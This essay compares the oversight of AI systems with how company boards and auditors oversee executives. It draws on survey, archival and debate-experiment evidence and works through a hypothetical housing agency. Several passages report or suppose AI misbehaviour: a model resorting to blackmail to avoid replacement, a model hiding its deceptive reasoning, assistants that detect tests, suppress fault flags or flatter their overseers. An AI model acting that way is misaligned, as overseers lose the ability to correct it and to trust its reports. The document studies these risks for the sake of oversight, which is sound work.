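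Logging does not close the information gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents also act on outside sources, such as a vendor's web page, that the person in charge never sees and might have rejected. Three reviewers also cannot read 200,000 logs in six weeks. Unlike the chief executive in the model, an AI system may lack access to its own reasons and can make false statements. A missing explanation is therefore not proof of concealment, and the agency has to check a full explanation against the logs before treating it as disclosure.

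Developers also try to train AI systems to be candid. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a list of dispositions for Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, should not secretly withhold effort, and should report unsafe behaviour by other copies of itself if asked. If such training worked completely, overseers could be as strict as they liked and the system would still tell them everything. But if Claude reports on other copies only when asked, someone still has to think of the question, as directors do with chief executives. Training can also make a model less candid. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that OpenAI penalised for showing deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs and kept the behaviour.

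The agency can question forty copies of its system, which a board cannot do with a chief executive. It could tell half of them that admitted mistakes will count against renewal and the other half that they will not. If both halves admit the same things, leniency is probably having no effect and the agency can stop offering it. If the answers differ, that suggests the system's admissions depend on their consequences. The test is easy to run and directly checks the disclosure channel's premise that leniency encourages admissions. It could still mislead if the copies recognised it as a test. Agreement among copies is also weak evidence that their answers are complete, because they share the same blind spots.

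Leniency may also not work as a reward for an AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that nobody knows how to apply financial penalties or social disapproval to one. Waiving a fine would not reward a system that the fine would not have deterred.

### Whether the system values control

A chief executive has obvious reasons to value control, but *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) argues that an AI system presumably has no interests of its own, such as salary or pride, and that conflicts of interest come from the companies that make or fund it. On this view, b belongs to the supplier, which keeps its contract if the agency renews. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) likewise holds that designers have an overriding incentive to maximise usage. An overseer can estimate what a contract is worth to a supplier, but it is harder to tell whether the supplier's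 interest has affected the system's answers.

A system could also act as if it valued control without wanting anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers only observed behaviour, so it counts an assistant as working against its user if it recommends more expensive options when the user seems rich. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that have come to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. Something similar could happen at the agency. If it keeps the versions of the system that write reassuring reviews and replaces the ones that write alarming reviews, after some years it will have a system that is good at avoiding replacement, though nobody designed it to be.

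There is also some direct evidence. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of a test in which it believed another model was about to replace it. The test was contrived, and the result is weak evidence of how a system answers a routine question about refusals in March. Still, it makes it hard to assume that b is always zero.

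### A circular choice

In the model, as b rises, the best arrangement for the owners changes from a strict combined body to a friendly combined body, and then to separate bodies.

An overseer of an AI system can't use b to decide how to set up the evaluation, because learning b would require the evaluation's result. A system that worked as its makers intended would put no value on keeping its authority, so b would be near zero, there would be no conflict, and one combined body would do best. A large b would mean the system is misaligned, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

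*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related criticism of standard economic models of delegation, which assume that the person delegating knows the agent's bias. It calls this assumption unrealistic for AI systems and treats alignment as uncertain from the start. Observing the system's recommendations may not resolve that uncertainty. In the formal model in *Choice via AI* (2026), an adviser's recommendations depend on its preferences and its interpretation of the situation, and the person it advises cannot observe the interpretation. Odd advice might therefore reflect odd preferences or a misreading, and observers can sometimes identify the preferences only in part.

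An overseer who doesn't know whether an AI system is attached to control can compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. In the worked case, an overseer who separates the roles needlessly loses about 1 per cent more than a strict combined body that hears everything. If the strict combined body meets with silence, it loses almost three times as much. Between these two arrangements, separation has the lower expected loss once the chance of silence exceeds about 1 in 200. Overseers should not adopt that figure, because most of the loss from silence in the model comes from advice that the chief executive goes without, and an AI system may not need any. But with better estimates of the losses, an overseer could make the same comparison using only a rough probability that the system is attached to control.

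A wider information gap has the opposite effect. As c rises, a separate monitor is more often uninformed, so b must be higher for separation to be the better choice. In the worked case, separation outperforms a friendly combined body once b exceeds 5.3 when c is 0.2, 8.5 when c is 0.5 and 42 when c is 0.9. Separation is therefore harder to justify for more opaque systems, even though they might seem to need separate monitors most.

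However, the argument holds only while mild oversight makes the system more candid. If the overseer has no advice that the system needs, a combined body learns no more from a secretive system than a separate one would, and opacity is no longer a reason to keep the roles together.

### The case against the analogy

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson argued that fears of AI agents seizing control do not fit what economists have learned about agents who fail their employers. A reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, pointed out that this reassurance assumes institutions or rivals can stop the abuse. Companies have courts, auditors and a labour market to help hold chief executives to their contracts, but an overseer who relies on the AI system under evaluation to find misconduct has weaker safeguards.

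*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* argues that existing models rarely include agents more intelligent than the people they work for, and that their results are brittle, but that extending them might still be useful. The friendly-board model is brittle in this way, since Gregor and Michaeli reversed its conclusion largely by changing what happens when the chief executive stays silent.

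Another difference is that boards change slowly, whereas an artificial agent can keep changing after someone delegates to it, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out. An understanding that overseers reach with this year's version of the housing system might not carry over to next year's. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that if a system changes faster than its overseers can understand and challenge it, they may lose practical control while keeping their formal authority.

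These objections seem to me to rule out copying the model's prescriptions. They apply mostly to the disclosure channel, which works only if the system responds to leniency. Dependence and belief are problems on the overseer's side and arise even if the system has no aims. Simple arithmetic can show how they work. The numbers in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

### The price of losing the adviser

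Suppose that a fault in the housing system would do 100 units of harm, and that withdrawing the system's authority would do 5. Withdrawal is worthwhile when the probability of a fault multiplied by 100 exceeds 5, so the agency should withdraw authority if the risk is above 5 per cent. If withdrawal also deprives the office of an adviser worth 10 units, the total loss is 15, and the agency will act only if the risk is above 15 per cent. A system with a 10 per cent risk would then keep its authority, even though nobody thinks it is safer.

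Counting the loss of the adviser is not a bias if the public really would lose 10 through late reports and unnoticed errors in other programmes. Even so, a threshold of 15 per cent is slightly too high, because a faulty system is probably also a poor adviser. If its advice is worthless whenever it is faulty, the correct threshold is 13.6 per cent.

The agency is biased when it counts a cost that it could avoid or that matters only to itself. If another supplier could replace the adviser for 2, the threshold should be 7 per cent. The bias is much larger when the office bears the whole cost of withdrawal and applicants bear most of the harm from a fault. An office that bears only 20 of the 100 in harm will not withdraw the adviser until the risk of a fault passes 75 per cent. The agency can check for this bias by asking what threshold someone would choose if they bore all the costs and harm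 and never used the system.

Dependence may also change how the AI system behaves, if the system responds to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyses a game in which one AI model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the work. In equilibrium, the solver misbehaves just often enough to leave the auditor indifferent about whether to check, so the rate of misbehaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Suppose checking lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and catching a fault raises it by 20. The auditor is then indifferent when 5 per cent of the work is faulty. If catching a fault also means losing an adviser worth 10, the gain falls to 10 and the rate of faulty work doubles to 10 per cent. Harsher penalties for the solver would not reduce this rate, because the auditor would respond by checking less. People in laboratory versions of the game respond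 to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts, so the equilibrium is a rough guide at best.

### Evidence that has passed through the system

A hypothetical set of 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them faulty, illustrates the belief channel. A test flags 80 per cent of the faulty systems and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the sound ones. Twenty faulty systems and 810 sound ones pass, so a system that passes has a 2.4 per cent risk of being faulty. If faulty systems can suppress half of their flags, 60 of them pass alongside the same 810 sound ones, and the true risk after a pass rises to 6.9 per cent. An overseer who does not know about the suppression still believes the risk is 2.4 per cent.

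If the faulty systems could suppress every flag, a system that passed the test would have an 11 per cent chance of being faulty. That is higher than the overseer's initial estimate of 10 per cent, because only sound systems would fail.

Suppression here need not be intentional. A system that helps write the test or summarises the results may overlook the kinds of faults it commits itself. As *The Compliance Gap* argues, even a perfectly rational reader cannot recover facts that left no trace in the text. But suspicion does help, since an overseer who guessed that half the flags were missing would work out the 6.9 per cent.

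The error can be far larger when a system adapts to the test. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. A company will release it only if it passes 1,000 tests without a fault. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random on 1 per cent of tasks, a clean record would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant that gained only from misbehaving, and could not tell tests from real use, would misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It would have a 37 per cent chance of passing, so a clean record would leave a 27 per cent risk. If it could recognise the tests, it would always pass, and the risk would stay at 50 per cent. The company would see the same clean record in all three cases.

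*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) proposes a game in which an agent's reward depends on what an evaluator observes, while a separate monitor sees everything the agent did. It proves that an equilibrium exists in which the monitor responds as well as it can to any conduct, including conduct that should never occur. But the proof assumes a monitor with the complete record and the capacity to use it, which the agency's reviewers lacked when they turned to the system for help.

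Dependence and belief can also compound each other. An overseer with a 5 per cent threshold would withdraw the system's authority if it knew the true risk was 6.9 per cent, but it believes the risk is 2.4 per cent and does nothing. Better evidence would change its decision. If the same overseer also counts 10 for the loss of its adviser, its threshold rises to 15 per cent, and it will renew the system's authority even after it learns the true risk.

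## Survey and archival evidence from boards and auditors

Company directors and auditors have held dual roles for decades, so their experience can show whether the predicted conflict appears among people. Researchers can measure how often boards replace their chief executives, or how investors react to a takeover, but they almost never see what a chief executive told the board or kept from it. The evidence is therefore better on the effects of strictness than on candour, which the disclosure channel depends on.

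### Directors who advise and directors who monitor

In 2006 Renée Adams, co-author of the friendly-board model, sent a questionnaire to all directors and chief executives living in Sweden who served at the country's 286 listed companies. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams 2009) analyses the replies of 502 directors (37 per cent of those she approached) and 126 chief executives and deputies (30 per cent).

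Directors rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 6. One statement about advising was "The CEO often asks me to provide advice and counsel," and one about monitoring was that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy. Other statements covered a recent strategic decision, including whether management had given them enough information and whether they had spoken up. The average director scored 3.96 on advising and only 2.50 on monitoring, and felt well informed (4.80). Directors who advised more monitored only slightly less, with a correlation of −0.11, so directors can do both.

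The table below converts Adams's estimates into odds. Each figure is the change in the odds of a higher answer when a director moves one step up the scale for advising or monitoring, holding age, board size, company size and several other factors constant.

| Statement | One step more advising | One step more monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave me enough information | +24% | −8% (not significant) |
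| I had a strong view about the decision | +30% | −5% (not significant) |
| I voiced my views | +59% | −22% |
| Other directors value my input | +56% | −11% (not significant) |
| Management values my input | +145% | −20% |

Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors reported taking less part in discussion, while those whom the chief executive often consulted reported taking more. Chief executives likewise reported valuing directors' input more when they often asked for advice, and less when the board mainly evaluated management.

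The first row comes closest to testing the model, and it supports only half of it. Advisers felt better informed, as the model would suggest. The model also predicts that the chief executive will share less with a board that monitors closely, but monitors did not feel clearly less informed. Adams did find that directors whose main job was in the company's own industry felt less informed the more they monitored, though the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

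Her results on friendship are similarly mixed. Directors who called themselves friends of the chief executive said he asked them for advice more often. But they did not report monitoring him any less, whereas in the model a friendly board is one that monitors less.

A survey is also a poor way to detect concealment, because a director will feel well informed if the chief executive has hidden information well. Adams didn't ask chief executives whether they gave directors enough information, since she doubted they would admit it if they had not. Directors and chief executives also disagreed about who made the final strategic decisions. Directors mostly thought the board did (4.95, against 2.92 for management), while chief executives put management first (3.93, against 3.55 for the board).

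The direction of causation is also uncertain. Being consulted may make directors speak up, or chief executives may consult directors who already speak up. For the disclosure channel, the survey is therefore good evidence that advice and information sharing are correlated, but weak evidence that monitoring reduces information sharing.

### Boards that spend their time monitoring

In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied what boards achieve rather than what directors believe, using companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from 1998 to 2006. Boards do much of their monitoring through their audit, executive pay and director nomination committees. Faleye and his co-authors counted a board as monitoring intensively if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three.

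Their working paper, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), gives the effect sizes. It covers 10,636 company-years and excludes financial firms and utilities. About 57 per cent of the boards met the definition.

These boards monitored better. In an average year 12.2 per cent of companies changed their chief executive, and an intensive board raised the probability by 1.5 percentage points. When a company's shares performed one standard deviation below average, the probability of a change rose by 3.3 points under an intensive board and by 1.2 points under other boards. Excess pay was also about 4.6 points lower under intensive boards, measured against what a company's size, performance and risk would predict.

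The same companies did worse where advice should matter. In a sample of 776 acquisitions, the buyer's shares returned 1.5 percentage points less over the three days around the announcement if its board monitored intensively. Faleye and colleagues also found that intensive monitoring was associated with lower company value, measured by Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The difference was 0.11, or about 5 per cent of the average of 2.10. It was 0.12 among complex companies, which presumably need more advice, and 0.02 among simple ones.

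This resembles the trade-off in the friendly-board model, but the cause may be different, because neither of the two explanations offered requires the chief executive to hide anything. The 2009 version attributes the result to directors' limited time for any one company, since more committee work leaves fewer hours for strategy. In a later summary, Faleye and colleagues (2010) add that a chief executive who doubts the board's support will avoid risky innovation, and they report that companies with intensive boards spent less on research and obtained weaker patents.

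One detail favours the explanation based on time. If a company had at least one independent director who sat on none of the three committees, its q was 0.086 higher, which almost cancelled the 0.097 that it lost in the same comparison by having an intensive board. A chief executive who kept quiet because he feared the monitors would have little reason to open up when one colleague of theirs had no committee work. But that colleague would have time to think about strategy. (He might also hear things in private that the others did not, and the data cannot exclude this.)

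Companies choose how to staff their committees, so the low value may have come first. Faleye and colleagues tried to address this by using each company's committee structure at the start of the period to predict its later value, and they found much the same result. They concede that only a controlled experiment could remove the doubt completely.

Outside pressure also explains some of the variation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, the share of S&P 1500 companies with intensive boards rose from 48 per cent in 2000 to 65 per cent in 2004, as new laws and stock-exchange rules gave independent directors more to do. It's unlikely that so many companies each came to need stricter monitoring for their own reasons in those four years.

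For an overseer of an AI system, this evidence is only indirectly relevant to the disclosure channel. It also suggests a simpler problem, which is limited time. The agency's three reviewers have six weeks, and checking the system leaves them less time to improve the grant programme.

### Friendly boards in takeovers

Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, tested the friendly-board model more directly, using social ties as an observable sign of friendliness. He counted a chief executive as connected to the board if the executive and a director belonged to the same club, charity or museum, sat on the same university's board of trustees, or earned MBAs from the same business school within a year of each other.

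Schmidt then scored the acquiring companies on their need for monitoring and the value of advice to them. Companies with plenty of spare cash and an entrenched chief executive who held little equity scored high on the need for monitoring. Those with complex businesses, inexperienced chief executives or expert directors scored high on the value of advice. If Adams and Ferreira are right, friendly boards should do badly in the first group and well in the second.

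Schmidt's 2009 dissertation covers 7,154 mergers between 1994 and 2006. Across all the deals, the buyer's shares rose by 0.15 per cent around the announcement if the chief executive had ties to the board and by 0.81 per cent if he did not. Ties lowered the return by 1.38 percentage points where the need for monitoring was above the median, but raised it by 1.91 points where the value of advice was above the median. The published article reports effects in the same directions.

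Studying takeovers helps with a problem that affects all comparisons of friendly and strict boards. If owners always picked the ideal board, each company would have the one that suited it, and the two kinds would appear to perform equally well. Schmidt argues that opportunities to buy another company often arise too quickly for a board to change, so some companies will face them with the wrong kind of board. He also removed the variation in social ties that other company characteristics could predict, and his results became stronger.

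This does not establish why the ties existed. *External Networking* points out that a powerful chief executive may bring in people he knows because he has inside information about their quality, which could help shareholders, or because he wants weaker monitoring later. Statistical adjustments can account for company size or the chief executive's age, but not for his motive.

Share prices also don't show what a chief executive and his friends on the board told each other. Schmidt suggests that social ties may work through shared values instead of disclosure, which would resemble the model's extension with boards that share the chief executive's bias. Investors would welcome a good deal whether it came from shared values or disclosure.

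Another possibility is that friendly boards leave chief executives freer to gamble. Schmidt looked at a set of deals from 1998 to 2001 that each lost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion. The chief executive had ties to the board in 64 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent of all deals in those years. But connected chief executives also made 58 per cent of the deals that gained shareholders more than $1 billion. *Is there a "Dark Side" to Monitoring?* links stronger monitoring to both smaller losses and smaller gains in deals from 1997 to 2006.

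Freedom to gamble would explain why results vary more under friendly boards. It less easily explains why the gains appear mainly where advice is valuable and the losses mainly where monitoring is. That pattern is the best archival evidence for Adams and Ferreira's theory, although nobody observed the conversations that are supposed to produce it.

*The Effects of CEO-Board Interpersonal Networks on Cross-Border Merger Outcomes* (Bhuyan, García-Feijóo and colleagues, 2025) found that buyers with friendly boards were more likely to complete their cross-border deals, provided that regulation, property rights and other institutions were strong. These buyers also performed better after the merger. A friendly board may be safer when other people are watching the company too. If so, leniency would be harder to recommend to an overseer who is the AI system's only check.

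Schmidt's losses also bear on the dependence channel. A director who overrules a member of his own club may suffer socially, much as the head of the housing agency would lose her assistant if she refused to renew it. But the comparison is loose, because the director can still do his job afterward.

### When the rules change the board

The best way to avoid the problem of chosen boards is to study companies that were required to change theirs. Between 2002 and 2003, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock-exchange rules forced some American companies to add outside directors, while others already had enough. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas used this difference in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* to estimate how outside directors affect a company.

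According to Adams's summary, company performance worsened when outsiders joined the board if information about the company was hard to obtain, and improved if it was easy to obtain. The study used financial analysts' forecasts to measure how hard each company was for outsiders to understand.

This design gives stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of boards that companies chose themselves, though it still assumes that the companies forced to change would otherwise have fared like the rest. It gives less evidence about the disclosure channel, because the rules changed who sat on the board and nobody recorded whether chief executives then became more guarded. Outsiders may have lacked facts because chief executives withheld them, or because a biotechnology company is hard to learn about in a few meetings a year.

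Either way, the result fits Adams and Ferreira's warning that independence does little good without access to information. The agency's panel of retired judges was independent but lacked that access.

### Auditors who also sell advice

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. The company may also buy tax advice, computer systems or consulting from the same firm, and the auditor might go easy on the accounts to protect those sales. The dependence channel is much easier to see here than on boards because the reward is a sum of money.

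American legislators first considered limits on auditors' sales of nonaudit services in the 1970s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. Researchers could study these sales on a large scale only after the US Securities and Exchange Commission made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first batch of these disclosures, from early 2001.

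They looked for signs of earnings management, or arranging the accounts to make profits look better or smoother than they are. One sign is a small earnings surprise, where profits are very close to what analysts expected. Another is a large amount of discretionary accruals. An accrual is an entry for income or a cost before the cash changes hands, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Researchers use a formula to predict a company's normal accruals and treat the rest as discretionary, meaning managers could have manipulated them.

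Companies that paid higher non-audit fees showed more of both signs. In the working-paper version of *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-audit Services and Earnings Quality*, Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002) interpret this as consistent with a stronger "economic bond" between auditor and client. They also found what they called "modest evidence" that companies tended to underperform their peers on the day they disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors shared the concern.

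In the same data, higher fees for the audit itself went with fewer signs of earnings management. If money from the client bought leniency, higher audit fees should have gone with more of these signs. A larger audit fee probably also pays for more checking, and if so, it is not a clean measure of how much the auditor depends on the client. The same may be true of non-audit fees, which could reflect the kind of company that buys advice.

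Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) examined this possibility. A company with very good or bad results tends to have unusual accruals even when nobody has manipulated them. If such companies also buy more consulting, perhaps because they are expanding or in difficulty, fees and accruals will rise together even if the auditor has done nothing wrong. When Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, their results no longer matched those of Frankel and colleagues. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and concluded that there was no systematic evidence of auditors giving up their independence.

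Not every result disappears after this adjustment. Faleye and colleagues found smaller discretionary accruals at firms whose boards monitored intensively, both with and without it.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the company may not survive the next year. This is a good test of dependence because the warning can hurt the client badly, and a client that fears one may change auditors.

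Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. They could also separate fees by type of service. Fees for designing financial computer systems showed no consistent link with restatements. Higher fees for some unspecified services were associated with more restatements, and higher tax fees with fewer. An auditor who handles a company's taxes may learn things that improve the audit. In Adams and Ferreira's model, an informed board monitors more closely for much the same reason.

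The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Accruals data are available for almost every company, but estimates based on them depend heavily on the formula. Going-concern opinions and restatements are definite events but much rarer. They are also more visible, so an auditor might resist pressure over them while giving way on a doubtful estimate that nobody will question. A total for all non-audit fees also mixes services that may help the audit with services that may harm it. The evidence doesn't establish either that selling advice generally makes auditors lenient or that they are immune to its influence.

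### From fees to help

These findings are hard to apply to AI overseers because the client pays the auditor, whereas the housing system helps the agency. The agency depends on the system more heavily than most auditors depend on any one company, since an audit firm that loses one client still has its staff, methods and other clients.

Auditors also have strong reasons to stay honest. DeFond and colleagues suggest that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs what an auditor could gain from pleasing one client. A public official who renews a faulty system may face an unpleasant hearing, but investors probably won't sue her. A null result for auditors may therefore be due to these deterrents, and be weak evidence about overseers who lack them.

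Every auditor in these studies depended on clients to some extent, because even those who sold no advice were paid for the audit. Researchers could compare more dependent auditors with less dependent ones, but had no fully independent group for comparison. If the audit fee already made auditors a little lenient and selling advice made them no more so, the studies would show no effect. To measure its own bias, an agency would need to compare its decisions with those of reviewers who never used the system.

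Fees are recorded in the accounts, but the time the system saves each reviewer is not, so a researcher could not yet repeat Frankel and colleagues' comparison across government offices. The agency could start logging how much of each reviewer's work passes through the system, then check whether the heaviest users are also the most reluctant to restrict it. Some of them would be heavy users because they already trusted the system, the same selection problem that affects the research on boards and auditors.

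The belief channel has the least support in this research because the studies of boards and auditors were not designed to detect it. Directors and auditors nearly always work from records the company has prepared, so there is no comparison group working from records it did not prepare. The closest case is an audit firm that designs a client's accounting system and then relies on what the system produces. Kinney and colleagues' finding on systems fees is mildly reassuring here, but it relies on restatements, which happen only after somebody notices a mistake. If the system's design hid an error from everyone, including the auditor, the company would never correct it, and the researchers would count its accounts as sound.

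## Experiments with people and models that judge an AI adviser

In an experiment, unlike in a boardroom, the researcher knows the right answer and controls what the judge sees. Researchers can therefore measure the belief channel, which they could barely detect in studies of boards and auditors.

Researchers call the most common set-up consultancy. An expert who knows the facts argues for one of two answers, and a judge who does not know them has to choose. Researchers pick the expert's answer at random, so half the time the expert argues for the wrong one, and the judge cannot tell when. To find out what judges lose by relying on a single expert, researchers compare consultancy with debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers to the same judge.

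### Judges who start with nothing

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy using questions about science-fiction stories. The experts had read the story but the judges had not, and because it was fiction, the judges could not know the answer from another source. Experts could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, but each extra round lowered their score slightly.

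When human experts, many of them from New York University's debating team, did the arguing, judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

Michael and colleagues then reviewed the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer. In 52 per cent of them, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in 20 per cent the judge had overlooked a clear argument from an honest one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a check that lets a false claim through and a person who carries out the check badly. Training can make reviewers more attentive, but even the most attentive reader of the housing agency's file would not find the refusals that nobody appealed.

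When the language model GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges' accuracy was 80 per cent in consultancies and 78 per cent in debates, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent), perhaps because they noticed that its arguments for wrong answers were clumsier.

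In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. They had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. Human judges answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly with no help, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. As before, the judges' most common mistake in consultancies was failing to get the crucial quotation from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

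An adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time still raised the judges' accuracy by 18 points, because they started with almost no information and the software verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such verification, an expert defending the wrong answer could simply make up a different story.

### Judges who already have a view

Most overseers already know something about a matter before they seek advice. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The judges answered, heard from GPT-4o in a consultancy or a debate, and answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent overall, and from 63 to 56 per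 cent among people with mainstream views.

The newest replication is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, and it arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy.

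| Experiment with human judges | Accuracy without advice | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

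A single adviser helped judges who knew nothing about the story but not judges who already had opinions. Prior opinions may not fully explain the difference, because the story experiments also gave judges verified quotations from a text they could not read, while Carro and colleagues' advisers had no such text to quote. None of the experiments in the table varied prior opinions and access to quotations separately.

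In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group started lower than the consultancy group and finished only 9 points above it. With 507 people spread over five conditions, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The 16-point improvement within the debate group, which was statistically significant, is better evidence.

Combining Rahman and colleagues' subgroups shows that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant, a lone adviser, in 84 per cent of the sessions in which it was right and 63 per cent of those in which it was wrong. Judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still followed bad advice more often than not.

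Those two rates allow a rough estimate of how judges would do with an adviser that is wrong less than half the time. If the adviser were right 90 per cent of the time, and judges followed it just as readily, they would be right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent alone. With an adviser that was right 52 per cent of the time, they would do no worse than they did alone. It therefore makes sense for the housing agency to ask its system about most things.

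But suppose the system is right about 90 per cent of housing questions and only 40 per cent of questions about its own mistakes. By the same arithmetic, the staff would answer 56 per cent of the second kind correctly, which is worse than they would do without the system's advice. An adviser's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far an overseer should trust what it says about itself.

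### Agreement, confidence and persuasion

An adviser can mislead a judge by agreeing with them, and language models are prone to sycophancy, which means telling users what they already believe. Rahman and colleagues chose the consultant's position at random, so in 90 sessions the consultant happened to defend a mistake the judge had made. Only 19 per cent of those judges ended up with the right answer, compared with 75 per cent of mistaken judges whom the consultant challenged.

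These consultants agreed by accident, and a model that flattered on purpose might do it more skilfully or more obviously. Either way, an overseer who starts out mistaken loses the chance to be corrected. This would happen to the head of the agency if she wrongly believed that the system was working well and it drafted a review that agreed with her.

Consultancy also made people overconfident. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale with consultancy and by 10 points with debate. The Brier score, a standard measure of this problem, averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25. Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if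 they had always answered "50 per cent".

People's confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy after debates. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements in which people were at least 85 per cent confident, 75 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all judgements. But this meant discarding almost three-quarters of the judgements. An overseer who can postpone difficult cases may be able to do that, but one with a renewal deadline probably can't.

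More persuasive advisers make the problem worse, at least when the judges are language models. Khan and colleagues had consultants write more and more versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to convince. As the consultants became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for the truth after ordinary training, so their arguments for false answers have more room to improve. In debates, however, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

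Choosing the most convincing of several drafts imitates, on a smaller scale, the common practice of training models on human approval. People rate answers, and developers reward the model for producing answers that are rated highly. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of training made evaluators accept more wrong answers. In consultancy, the researchers tell the expert to defend a falsehood. Training on approval can have a similar effect without that instruction, because an answer that merely looks right earns the same reward as one that is right. An agency that kept only the versions of its system that wrote reassuring reviews would also be rewarding persuasiveness.

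### Advisers that choose their own answers

Researchers have criticised consultancy for making the lone adviser look worse than it is, since a real adviser would seldom defend an answer it would not give on its own. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes this criticism but also says that consultancy can induce automation bias, which overseers face whether or not the adviser is sincere.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the adviser was a strong model that solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its own solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs, a second strong model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided.

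The lone adviser's arguments made the judge more likely to agree, whether the solution was right or wrong. So an adviser that honestly mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, and argues well for it, may still persuade the judge to approve it. In three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, adding a critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected right ones.

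In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and its advice made no difference to the result. But the judge checked the solution for itself much less often when it had a critic's advice. More advice can therefore reduce the checking that would have revealed whether any of the advice was good. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a computer could verify the answers to these tasks, which is not true of most of a housing agency's decisions.

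An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), also used weaker models as judges, over a wider range of tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not reliably beat a judge working alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

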